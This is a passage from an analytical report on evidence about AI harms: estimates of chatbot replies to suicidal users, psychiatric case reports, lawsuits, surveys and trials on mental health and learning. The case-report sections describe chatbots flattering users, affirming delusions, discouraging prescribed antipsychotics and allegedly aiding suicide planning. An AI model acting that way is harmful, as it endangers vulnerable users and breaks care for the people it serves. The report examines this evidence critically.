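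These percentages are small, but ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). The update gave no new share, but if the October share still held, about 1.35 million users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week.

OpenAI stresses that these shares are uncertain and may change materially as its methods improve. A detector for something this rare will raise some false alarms unless it is set so strictly that it misses too many real cases. If OpenAI's detector wrongly flagged 1 in every 2,000 users, false alarms would make up a third of the 0.15%.

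To get from 0.15% of ChatGPT's users to a number of US conversations, Mengesha and colleagues took the following steps:

1. They collected figures for ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, which grew from 140 million in January 2024 to 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025, and filled in the months between with straight lines.
2. They scaled these up to cover all chatbots, using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to such services, which fell from about 75% to about 60%.
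3. They assumed that 18% of users were in the United States. This gave 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
4. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week. In January 2024 that is about 51,000 conversations a week. Summed over each year, it comes to about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
5. They estimated the share of undesired replies from OpenAI's test results: 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, after GPT-5 came out, and 8% from October, after its update.

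Multiplying the conversations by the share of undesired replies gives the harm.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with an undesired reply (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm rate | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The chatbots handled a typical conversation about self-harm better in 2025 than in 2024, but people had so many more of these conversations that the total number of bad replies still grew.

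On the same assumptions, chatbots mishandled about 130,000 conversations in January 2024, 640,000 in July 2025 and 130,000 again in December 2025. The monthly total fell by about four-fifths between July and December 2025, but the annual figures show only an increase. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period. Using shorter periods would help where the data allow it.

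### Four labels and their probabilities

The method's last step is to label each harm according to whether exposure and the harm rate are rising or falling. A harm is "escalating" if both are rising, "mitigating" if exposure is rising but the rate is falling, "concentrating" if exposure is falling but the rate is rising, and "receding" if both are falling. It is "unclassifiable" if the direction of either is unclear from the evidence.

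Conversations about self-harm are classified as "mitigating". The label is easy to misunderstand, because a harm can be "mitigating" even as the number of victims grows. It also doesn't reflect scale, so a "concentrating" harm that affects millions may deserve more attention than an "escalating" one that affects dozens.

Because the inputs are uncertain, the researchers also attach a probability to each label. They choose an uncertainty factor *u* for each of the four estimates (harm and exposure in each year), so that the true value has a 95% chance of falling between the estimate divided by *u* and the estimate multiplied by *u*. Here they use 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, so harm in 2025 could plausibly be anywhere from 2 million to 8 million. They then draw random values from these ranges many times, and the probability of each label is the share of draws that receive it. They count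 changes of less than about 5% as flat.

With these inputs, the harm rate falls in about 82% of the draws, rises in about 14% and is flat in the rest. The researchers then apply a penalty for disagreement between draws. They subtract the 14% from the 82% and treat only the difference, about 68%, as classifiable. They divide that share between mitigating and escalating in the original proportions and count everything else as unclassifiable. The published result is 58.6% mitigating, 9.8% escalating and 31.6% unclassifiable, so the 58.6% is not the probability that the harm rate fell. For driverless cars, where the researchers assumed much less uncertainty about harm, the same procedure gives 91% mitigating.

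The penalty is a sensible guard against overconfidence, but the percentages look more exact than they are. The uncertainty factors are rough judgements. The researchers also drew errors in harm and exposure independently, although they calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad replies. Overestimating the number of conversations would therefore inflate the harm by the same proportion and leave the rate unchanged.

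### How much of the estimate survives scrutiny

The fall in the harm rate from 60% to 33% depends almost entirely on the last of the five steps. The 60% for 2024 is an assumption about how often chatbots replied badly, and the 33% is an average of three such assumptions, weighted by how many people used chatbots each month. OpenAI's scores for replies are therefore the most important evidence to check when judging whether chatbots got safer per conversation.

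Those scores come from tests on conversations that OpenAI picked because they were likely to produce a bad reply. In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The real share of bad replies in 2024 was probably well below 60%. If it was 6%, and later shares were also ten times lower, chatbots mishandled 240,000 conversations in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, which is a tenth of the published totals but the same trend.

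The tests may also exaggerate the trend. According to the addendum, OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly. An old model will do poorly on its own failures, and a new one would look better even if it failed just as often on different cases.

Other measures suggest a smaller improvement. Going from 60% to 8% is a fall of 87%, but clinicians who compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o found only 52% fewer undesired answers on hard conversations about suicide. Suppose bad replies stayed at 60% until September 2025 and then fell by 52%, to 29%. The harm rate for 2025 would still fall, but to about 49% instead of 33%, and the total would be about 6 million conversations instead of 4 million.

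All of OpenAI's measures show improvement, including its estimate that undesired replies in real use fell by 65% after August. So ChatGPT probably did improve, though the size of the improvement is uncertain and OpenAI was assessing its own product.

The 0.15% figure matters a great deal for the totals but less for the rate. If the true figure is twice as high, exposure and harm both double and the rate stays the same. Nobody has a figure for 2024 to compare it with. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm in early 2025. The share may well have changed since 2024. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often the longer they have had it, and daily users have more chances to mention suicide in a given week than people who open it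 once. If the share in 2024 was 0.10%, exposure grew 4.5-fold rather than threefold.

The user numbers look too high by the end of 2025. The estimate for December is 243 million weekly US users, but Mengesha and colleagues elsewhere put the number of American adults who use the internet at around 249 million. Nearly all of them would have to be using a chatbot every week. The estimate is presumably too high partly because it counts people who use both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini twice. It may also be too high because it assumes a fixed US share of 18%, while OpenAI says its users have become more global.

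Applying ChatGPT's figures to every other chatbot requires a bigger assumption. By the end of 2025, other companies had about 40% of the market, and Google had published nothing comparable for Gemini as of May 2026. Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, had 45 million monthly users worldwide in 2025. It is popular with teenagers, who feature in most of the best-known suicide cases, and its characters tend to agree with users. Its rate of harm could be much higher than ChatGPT's without changing the overall average much. Mengesha and colleagues suggest separate estimates for teenagers and for character chatbots, which would probably be more useful than a more accurate average.

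The estimate also assumes each at-risk user has one conversation a week. Some will have had several, and a conversation that continues into a second week counts twice. OpenAI's 0.15% also covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the monitoring question includes milder suicidal thoughts and self-harm.

Finally, the number of undesired replies doesn't measure how many people were harmed. OpenAI counts any reply that does not fully meet its guidelines, which could include a kind and sensible one that leaves out a helpline. The clinicians who rated replies agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. Some users will have ignored bad replies, and harm may also have followed good ones. The count also doesn't show whether chatbots cause self-harm at all.

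The estimate is still useful because it gives a plausible direction for the harm rate and shows which missing figures matter most, above all the share of bad replies in a random sample of real conversations. But nobody should quote the 4 million as the number of people harmed.

### Harms that could not be classified

Mengesha and colleagues tried the same method on three other harms and could not classify any of them.

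For investment scams that use deepfakes, the researchers relied on complaints to the FBI about investment fraud, which rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. Most victims never complain, many who do don't say whether AI was involved, and nobody knows how many people saw a scam and ignored it. The researchers suspect that attempts are growing faster than losses, which would mean the harm is being mitigated, but they can't show it.

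Wrongful arrests after a mistaken face match were no easier to estimate. The American Civil Liberties Union has documented two cases for 2024, which is surely an undercount. State and local police carry out most of the searches that could lead to such arrests, and nobody keeps a national tally of them.

The third harm was data breaches at large financial firms after AI-enabled cyberattacks. In the main industry dataset, breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year while breaches across the whole financial sector rose by 40%, probably because different organisations contributed data each year. Firms also rarely report failed attacks, so there is no count of attempts. Financial firms have to disclose breaches to government authorities, so those authorities may already have the missing numbers and could attempt the calculation.

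## Testing whether chatbots damage mental health

According to OpenAI, more than a million people a week show signs of planning or intending suicide while using ChatGPT, but this figure doesn't show whether the chatbot made any of them better or worse. Randomised trials are the best way to find out, but few exist. Much of what the public believes about chatbots and mental health comes from cases of individual patients.

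### Patients and their chat logs

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history who came to a British emergency department. He had slept about five hours in six nights and believed that his brain had been rewired and perfected. A week earlier he had taken a large dose of psilocybin mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Since then he had been talking to ChatGPT at length, and he later gave his doctors a transcript.

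ChatGPT mostly agreed with him. When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, one reply was "You're not crazy… you might be a prototype for what's next." When he asked why he was in hospital, it suggested that other people could mistake his experience for a mental health crisis. It discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic the hospital had just prescribed, and recommended supplements. It also gave some sound advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan.

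Shah and Morrin think the drugs probably caused the episode and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. His recovery doesn't help to separate the effects of the drugs from those of the chatbot, because he stopped taking drugs, slept, received treatment and stayed off ChatGPT during the same few weeks.

The evidence that ChatGPT affected his treatment is better, but still not conclusive. He refused olanzapine in the emergency department and gave the chatbot's advice as a reason. But he accepted the drug once he was on the ward, then refused it again weeks later at a private hospital, after he had agreed to restrict his use of ChatGPT. He may simply have disliked taking it.

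In another case, a chatbot seems to have interfered with treatment for an existing illness. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. After six weeks on an antipsychotic he had hardly improved. A support worker learned that he was spending several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, which agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses. His doctors switched him to monthly injections, and his delusions weakened over about three months.

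The chatbot, Noah, is unlikely to have caused this man's psychosis, since he already had a diagnosis when he began spending his evenings with it, but it could plausibly explain why his pills weren't working. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas don't reproduce any of the conversations, though, so readers can't check what he asked or what the chatbot wrote.

A chat log can help to establish whether the chatbot use or the illness came first. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at hospital with delusions of grandeur after a week of insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. Her parents had found thousands of messages to a chatbot going back three months, so the conversations started well before the crisis. The chatbot had told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its replies about past lives suggested that she had supernatural powers. But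 she also had a cold and a slight fever. Confusion with fever can have a physical cause, and her doctors investigated that possibility extensively.

Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues (2026), in *The Parallel Consultation*, cite a review that catalogued 26 apparent cases of psychosis during heavy chatbot use, plus two of depression and suicide. They warn that such case reports can't establish how common the problem is or what causes it. Doctors choose which patients to write about, and they are less likely to write about one whose chatbot told him to see a doctor. The man with the transcript later gave the same prompt to a different language model, which did suggest that he speak to a doctor.

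### Lawsuits

The best-known allegations against chatbot companies involve teenagers who died by suicide. In Raine v. OpenAI, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) recounts the case of Sewell Setzer III, who died in 2024 at age 14 after an intense relationship with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued, and Character.AI has since settled with her and other families.

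These boys' deaths and their use of the chatbots are undisputed, but whether the chatbots contributed to the deaths is disputed. A settlement leaves that question open, because it ends a case without a verdict and a company may settle for many reasons. In *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) class the suicide lawsuits as allegations that no court has decided and that are neither representative of the population nor proof of cause.

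A lawsuit can produce better evidence than a news story because lawyers can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. But the complaint that opens the case is one side's account, and that side's lawyers choose which messages to quote from what may be months of conversation. Even a verdict for a family would only settle what happened to one person.

### How many suicides coincidence would produce

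Worldwide, about 9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. If those users died by suicide at the world rate, and ChatGPT had no effect on any of them, the number of deaths among them would be:

800,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 72,000 a year

That is almost 200 deaths a day. The true figure could be quite different, because ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age and country. But a few dozen deaths among users would be surprising only if the estimate were several thousand times too high. Some of the people who died would have told the chatbot how they felt, and some of those would have received a bad reply. So grieving families would be finding disturbing conversations on their children's phones even if chatbots had never changed the outcome.

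A real effect could also go unnoticed among this many deaths. If ChatGPT raised or lowered the suicide rate among its users by 1%, about 720 more or fewer people would die each year, compared with 72,000 otherwise. Nobody could tell which deaths were the additional ones, and the people whose deaths were prevented would not appear in news reports or court filings.

Counting cases therefore can't show that chatbots cause suicide, however many cases the databases contain. In a particular case, though, a transcript can provide evidence for or against the chatbot having contributed. It matters a good deal whether the user or the chatbot first raised an idea, and whether the user then acted on something they were unlikely to have found elsewhere. Shah and Morrin mention a patient who became psychotic after taking bromide, reportedly because a chatbot had suggested it. Bromide is toxic and hardly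 anybody takes it by chance, so if that account is right, the chatbot's involvement is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Published cases also cannot show that the risk is small, because doctors write up so few cases. Twenty-six cases of psychosis among 800 million people would be one in 31 million, far below the rate of psychosis from all causes.

### What the research covers

Diel and colleagues searched five databases for work on how chatbots built on language models might harm mental health. They screened 3,137 records and kept 119 articles, which they sorted by topic and strength of evidence.

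| Topic | Articles | Kind of work | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms in general | 32 | All conceptual | Speculative |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | 18 vignette studies | Bad replies occur; their effect on users is unknown |
| Relying on chatbots to think | 15 | Mixed, with 3 experiments | Strongest of the five |
| Emotional dependence | 36 | 19 correlational surveys taken at one time | Consistent links, but cause unclear |
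| Psychosis | 7 | 6 conceptual, 1 vignette study | Largely speculative |

"Conceptual" articles are essays, theories and editorials that report no new data. They make up all of the first group and nearly all of the work on psychosis. Writers in the first group named 22 kinds of harm, from false information to grief when a company shuts a chatbot down, but Diel and colleagues found that it remains unclear how often these harms occur and how they affect users. The strongest evidence concerns thinking and academic performance, which have more to do with learning than with illness.

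In the only study of psychosis with data, researchers sent chatbots messages from simulated users whose delusions gradually grew. The chatbots reinforced the delusions to varying degrees, and did so more readily when the user hinted at a false belief than when the user stated it openly. This is worrying because a person who is becoming ill may well begin with hints. Because the users were simulated, the study can't show whether the chatbots' replies would have strengthened a real patient's belief.

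Another weakness of vignette studies is that researchers usually start each test in a new chat, whereas real users often have long histories with a chatbot that has stored details about them. Diel and colleagues note that replies get worse as a conversation goes on. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes clinicians' view that a minority of users seem to drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, rarely with a single tipping point. If so, a chatbot could pass a test of individual replies and still be dangerous over a month. The 13-year-old girl's log ran to thousands of messages, and probably no single one would have looked decisive.

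The review by Diel and colleagues deliberately excluded research on benefits, so it cannot be used to weigh benefits against harms. It included unreviewed preprints and did not grade the quality of individual studies. Its search ended in November 2025, and the case reports above all came out in 2026. Still, it would take many new studies to change the overall picture for psychosis, on which the review found only one dataset, which included no patients.

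### Surveys of users

Surveys do involve real users, and some are large. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) covered 20,847 people, about a tenth of whom used AI daily. According to a summary by Kahlon and colleagues, more frequent use was associated with a roughly 30% greater risk of moderate depression.

A gap of that size could appear even if chatbots had no effect on anyone's mood. Suppose that 100 in every 1,000 adults are depressed, and that 13% of depressed people use a chatbot daily, compared with 10% of everyone else. Then 13 of the 103 daily users would be depressed (12.6%), compared with 87 of the other 897 people (9.7%). Daily users would be 30% more likely to be depressed, but only because depression had led a few more people to use the chatbot. This is called reverse causation, because the supposed effect produces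 the supposed cause.

There are good reasons to expect that some people turn to chatbots because they are already struggling. Diel and colleagues describe a study of Danish high school students in which those who used chatbots for social support were lonelier than other students and had less support from people. They said they turned to the chatbot because of bad moods, loneliness and the need to confide in someone. Kahlon and colleagues cite a US survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, 19% of whom had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Those who had were more likely to have recently discussed their mental health with a doctor, with 1.89 times the odds. Many were presumably already struggling, although some may just be more willing to talk about their feelings with both doctors and chatbots.

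What people use a chatbot for seems to matter more than how often they use it. *Beyond Frequency*, a study of Chinese university students, found practically no link between overall use and depressive symptoms after adjusting for other differences between students. Particular uses were linked to symptoms, but only weakly. The table gives standardised coefficients, where 0 means no link and a positive number means more symptoms.

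| Use of AI | Link with depressive symptoms |
|---|---|
| Writing assistance | 0.060 |
| Programming or debugging | 0.057 |
| Chat or companionship | 0.039 |
| Creative work | −0.048 |
| Translation | −0.058 |
| Searching for information | −0.089 |

The companionship figure does not by itself show that AI companions make students depressed. The figure for programming is higher, and few people would conclude that debugging with AI causes depression. It seems more likely that students who need help with code or essays differ from other students in ways the survey didn't fully capture, such as how much pressure they are under. Whatever explains the programming result might also explain the companionship result.

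Surveys of "AI dependence" also rely on questionnaires that nobody has shown to detect a disorder. Researchers often adapt them from questionnaires about smartphones or social media, and some don't separate needing a chatbot emotionally from needing it for work. In one study of 1,000 users that Diel and colleagues cite, 76% were classed as having light to moderate dependence. A definition that covers three-quarters of users probably includes a good deal of ordinary behaviour. Diel and colleagues point out that researchers have yet to check the questionnaires against clinical assessments, and that some people consider their bond with a chatbot a good thing.

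### Whether distress or chatbot use comes first

Researchers can learn something about the direction of cause by surveying the same people twice. If dependence on chatbots makes people unhappy, those who were more dependent in the first survey should have become unhappier by the second. If unhappiness makes people dependent, those who were unhappier at first should have become more dependent.

Huang and colleagues followed 3,843 adolescents over time, in a study that Diel and colleagues summarise. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later anxiety and depression. A desire to escape from problems explained part of the link. This suggests that troubled teenagers turn to chatbots to cope, and it is the best evidence that simple surveys overstate the harm.

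The study doesn't show that chatbots are harmless to teenagers. An average over thousands of adolescents would barely change if a chatbot badly harmed three of them. The study also measured dependence, and a user can get dangerous advice without being dependent.

Other research points to effects in both directions. Diel and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of others) of 21 papers, which found that more chatbot use was associated with more loneliness, and vice versa. A lonely person might start talking to a chatbot, see less of their friends as a result, and end up lonelier. In that case, loneliness would cause chatbot use (reverse causation), and chatbot use would also cause harm. Surveying the same people only twice may miss this loop, particularly if it takes longer than the gap between the surveys.

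### Randomised trials

In a four-week trial, Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation. According to Diel and colleagues, the assignment did not significantly affect problematic use. But people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse social and psychological outcomes and depended on it more.

Readers would probably infer too much from the statement that a randomised trial linked heavier chatbot use to worse outcomes, though it is accurate. Participants were randomly assigned a version of the chatbot but chose how much to use it, so the result about heavy users is open to the same objections as a survey. Lonelier people, for example, may have used it more because they were lonely. Everyone in the trial also had a chatbot, so the results can't show how they would have fared without one.

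(Diel and colleagues are inconsistent about this trial. They describe it as randomised when discussing dependence, but write in their list of limitations that they identified no randomised trials. Anyone citing the review for the absence of trials should know this.)

Trials of this size are also far too small to detect changes in the outcomes that worry people most, such as suicide. At the world suicide rate, the chance of even one suicide among 981 people in four weeks is about 1 in 150. Even if chatbots doubled the suicide rate, researchers would need to follow roughly 240,000 people in each of two groups for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting it, and one group would have to stay off chatbots throughout. No ethics committee would approve a trial designed to find out whether a product kills people, and many participants told to stay off chatbots would use one anyway.

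Trials are better suited to common, milder outcomes, such as mood, sleep and time spent with friends. If a trial found that a certain design made people lonelier, that would make some of the individual cases more plausible, though it would not prove that the design also causes suicide.

A company can accidentally run a crude experiment on its users when it closes a chatbot. The companion chatbot Soulmate closed for all its users at once, whatever their mood, so reverse causation isn't a concern. Diel and colleagues describe interviews with 58 of those users, who compared the loss to the death of a loved one. Some tried to recreate their companion with another chatbot. People who agree to such an interview are probably among the most attached, so the study can't show how common the grief was. But it is unusually good evidence that a company's decision to close a chatbot caused distress.

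### Benefits

Chatbots may also improve mental health, and researchers have tested this more directly. Diel and colleagues acknowledge that the first meta-analyses show promise for chatbots as a treatment. These studies typically test chatbots that are built for mental health, have added safeguards or are supervised by clinicians. Most of the alarming cases involve people using a general-purpose chatbot alone, often for hours. A supervised tool could help patients even if ordinary chatbots harm some users, so results from one are weak evidence about the other.

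The broad meaning of "chatbot" adds to the confusion. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of existing reviews, defines the term broadly enough to include older programs that choose their replies from a fixed decision tree. These programs may not help their users, but they can't make up delusional claims, such as that a user has supernatural powers. When a company cites research showing that chatbots relieve depression, it's worth checking which kind the researchers tested.

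In the US survey of young people, 92% of those who had sought mental health advice from a chatbot rated it as somewhat or very helpful. According to Kahlon and colleagues, the survey's investigators cautioned that chatbots tend to flatter, which may explain some of these ratings. High ratings also don't rule out harm, since the man in Shah and Morrin's report would probably have rated ChatGPT highly on the night he was admitted.

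Other accounts are harder to dismiss. Some people told interviewers that they used a chatbot because they couldn't afford a therapist, or because a psychologist hadn't given them the answers they wanted. For someone with no other help, even a mediocre chatbot might be better than nothing. Kahlon and colleagues describe a set of interviews with 19 users. Most had good experiences, and they sometimes found the advice "life-changing".

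In the same interviews, some people said they felt rejected at their lowest point when a chatbot responded to signs of distress with a safety message telling them to seek professional help. One began to hide things from the chatbot. If many users do this, a company could tighten its safeguards and see fewer signs of suicidal thinking in its data even though just as many users were suicidal.

### The claim of a public health emergency

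Psychologists and campaigners met at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill on 19 and 20 October 2026 to discuss the psychological harms of AI, according to the AI Psychological Research Coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026). SmarterArticles quotes Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group and partner of the event, as saying, "We are in a public health emergency." Hashad added that even AI companies don't understand the psychological damage their products can cause.

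The organisers expected more than 75 academics from 45 universities to attend the conference, but it was also partly a campaigning event. Fairplay (2026), a children's advocacy group, had announced the organisers' launch in February under the name AI Psychological *Harms* Research Coalition, and the coalition describes its literature review as an effort to bridge research and advocacy. Lawyers and parents also took part, Chatterjee (2026) reported in *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health* for the US broadcaster NPR.

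Researchers who have examined the evidence are cautious about what it shows. Diel and colleagues call the work on chatbots and psychosis "largely speculative and basic". Shah and Morrin had a transcript of a chatbot encouraging a psychotic man, but they would not say that the chatbot had contributed to his illness.

Part of the disagreement is about what makes something an emergency. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist who helped to convene the conference, has surveyed more than 2,000 middle school pupils in one US state. Over half used chatbots, and between two and four in every classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. A parent could reasonably find these figures alarming for a technology this new, but they measure how many children use chatbots and what they prefer, not whether they are worse off.

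The evidence doesn't support calling chatbots a "public health emergency" if that means they are already causing illness or death on a large scale. None of the studies above shows that chatbots have raised rates of suicide, psychosis or depression. The studies don't rule it out either, and even a substantial rise in suicides would be hard to detect. Most of the research so far could not have found such an effect, so calling the evidence speculative is a judgement on that research.

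An expert workshop held for the World Health Organization in January 2026 chose wording that is easier to defend. According to SmarterArticles, its more than 30 specialists recommended that governments and industry treat the use of generative AI as a public mental health *concern*. The recommendation covered general-purpose chatbots as well as those sold for therapy, and the specialists also wanted long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence to be tracked.

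The Chapel Hill participants agreed on seven areas for research, the first of which is mental illness, including crises and deaths. Trials can help least in this area because the worst outcomes are so rare. Progress will probably depend on medical records that note whether a patient was using a chatbot and what for. Few records are likely to contain this now. Kahlon and colleagues report that clinicians don't yet routinely ask about AI, and 63% of the young Americans who had turned to a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody.

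## Measuring effects on learning, skills and jobs

A student who gets a chatbot to write her homework will probably get a better mark. If she also learns less, the loss builds up over months, and she and her teacher have no single event to report to an incident database. The same is true of a doctor who slowly gets worse at spotting tumours, or a graduate who can't find work because companies have stopped advertising junior posts. Researchers can detect such harms only by comparing people who use AI with similar people who don't, or one period with another.

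The OECD's monitor does have an entry about learning, *Generative AI Use by Students Causes Significant Decline in Academic Performance* (2026). It describes a study of more than 25,000 Chinese students, and the monitor counts the whole study as one incident.

Learning is easier to study than skill at work or employment because schools already test their students. The scoping review in the previous section found its strongest evidence of harm in learning.

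### The Turkish school experiment

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment, which tested two chatbots in mathematics lessons with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic and solved examples on the board, the students practised on their own, and then they took an exam without notes or laptops. Every exam question closely resembled a practice question, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

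The groups differed only in what they could use while practising. One group had its textbook and notes. Another had GPT Base, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked much like ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had hidden instructions to give hints instead of answers. The instructions also contained the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes. The researchers assigned whole classes to each group, but the school had already placed students in those classes at random.

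The table gives average scores out of 100, adjusted for differences such as earlier grades. The scores come from the working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

| | Textbook only | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 28 | 42 | 65 |
| Exam, without help | 32 | 27 | 32 |

Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group in practice and 17% lower in the exam. The 17% is relative to the textbook group's score, and the gap in marks was 5.4 out of 100, with a margin of error from about 1 mark to 10. That gap is about 0.2 standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely students' scores vary, and would move an average student in a year group of 100 down by about eight places.

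GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but made almost no difference to exam scores. The margin of error excludes a loss of more than about 3 marks, so the result is fairly good evidence that the tutor did little harm, but not that it taught students anything extra.

GPT Base may have harmed learning because it gave students wrong answers, or because they didn't have to work out the right ones themselves. To find out which, Bastani and colleagues sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. It was right 51% of the time, and most of its mistakes were errors of logic. Those errors lowered students' practice scores on the affected problems but made little difference to exam scores on the matching questions. The researchers conclude that the main problem was students using the chatbot as a "crutch". If so, the result still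 matters now that chatbots rarely get school mathematics wrong, because a more accurate chatbot would raise practice scores further without making students do any more of the thinking.

Students with GPT Base did not notice that they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. Surveys that ask students whether AI helps them learn are therefore poor evidence that it does.

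The exam came straight after the practice, so the experiment measured how much students learned from a single lesson. It doesn't show that they became worse at mathematics in general, or that the gap lasted. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) adds that the study covered one subject in one school, when chatbots were still a novelty.

### Experiments that find gains

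Other experiments have found that ordinary chatbots help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 students at an American college up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half of them could use ChatGPT or any other AI. Everyone then took a short test without AI.

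Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 SD) on the first test than the others, who averaged 56.3%. In an unannounced second test a week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 SD). A gap that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time, so the evidence that the gain lasted is only suggestive. The immediate gain is also a little doubtful, because more students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test. Leaving out those who admitted it cuts the gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules in the second test.

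The students in Turkey mostly asked for answers, while the American students most often asked ChatGPT to explain something. This could explain the opposite results. Contractor and Reyes found that students who used ChatGPT only to do the work for them wrote much better essays at first, but had lost this advantage a week later. However, that group was only 9% of the chatbot users, or about six people. They also chose to use it that way, and may have been less interested in the subject to begin with.

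Experiments that randomly steer students towards one kind of use are better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six, and in four of them, steering students away from just collecting answers raised their later test scores. But hints aren't always better than answers. In a review that Stanford University published in November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues describe a trial in which American college students learned more from a chatbot that immediately gave the answer and an explanation than from one that started with encouragement and hints. They also summarise *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025), in which university students with an AI tutor did better than those with only a textbook. Students who could use the tutor from the start did better than those who had to read for ten minutes first.

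Walker and colleagues found 52 studies of AI in education that were strong enough to show cause and effect, up from 20 in their March review. The results are mixed even among large trials of tools meant for teaching:

- In Sierra Leone, 1,423 students took part in an eight-week trial in which teachers built Google's Gemini into half of their mathematics lessons. Scores rose by 0.26 SD compared with standard lessons. Google helped to run the trial.
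- In the United States, nearly 7,000 students in 20 schools practised mathematics on a computer, some with an AI tutor. The tutor slowed them down and did not improve their overall results on a later test.
- In Turkey, 193 teachers took part in a trial of an AI assistant for planning lessons and writing materials. Average exam scores did not change, but scores fell among students whose teachers had been weaker to begin with. Nobody had told the students that their teachers were using AI.

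An average across studies can hide this variety. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 SD. A September 2026 meta-analysis by Strohmaier and colleagues, listed in Stanford SCALE's repository of research on AI in education, found a gain of 0.57 SD in mathematics and no sign of publication bias (the tendency for studies with striking results to be published more often). *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, however, examined 1,840 results from 67 earlier meta-analyses and found severe publication bias and extreme differences between studies.

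A pooled figure can depend on whether students could use AI during the final test, so this is worth checking before relying on one. Contractor and Reyes included only tests taken without AI. In the Turkish school experiment, GPT Base raised practice scores by almost half a standard deviation but lowered exam scores by a fifth of a standard deviation, so the result it would add to an average depends on which scores are pooled.

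Short trials may also miss effects on how hard people try. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports experiments with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. Once the AI was removed, people who had used it did worse and were more likely to give up than those who hadn't.

### Homework outside the laboratory

Contractor and Reyes don't claim that AI will raise learning overall. The students in their study had a fixed period and little else to do, so those who saved time on writing spent more time reading. At home, they might have spent the saved time with friends instead.

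There is evidence that many students use AI to save time. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require moving points and lines on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27% among college students, 31% among high school students and 9% among middle school students. It hardly changed among ten-year-olds. In placement tests, the gap appeared only when students were unsupervised. The researchers couldn't see who used AI, but it is hard to think of another explanation for this pattern.

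The evidence that students also learned less is weaker. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would otherwise have got 60% of word problems right would get about 53% right. This estimate uses only 6,698 answers, and its margin of error runs from a 2% fall to a 44% fall in the odds.

Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI can explain why the odds rose by 85% in unsupervised tests while they fell in supervised ones. But the two changes could have different causes. Cheating with AI would explain the rise, while the fall could also come from something like a decline in reading skills, which would affect word problems more than graphs. AI is a likely cause of the fall, but the rise in unsupervised tests doesn't rule out other causes.

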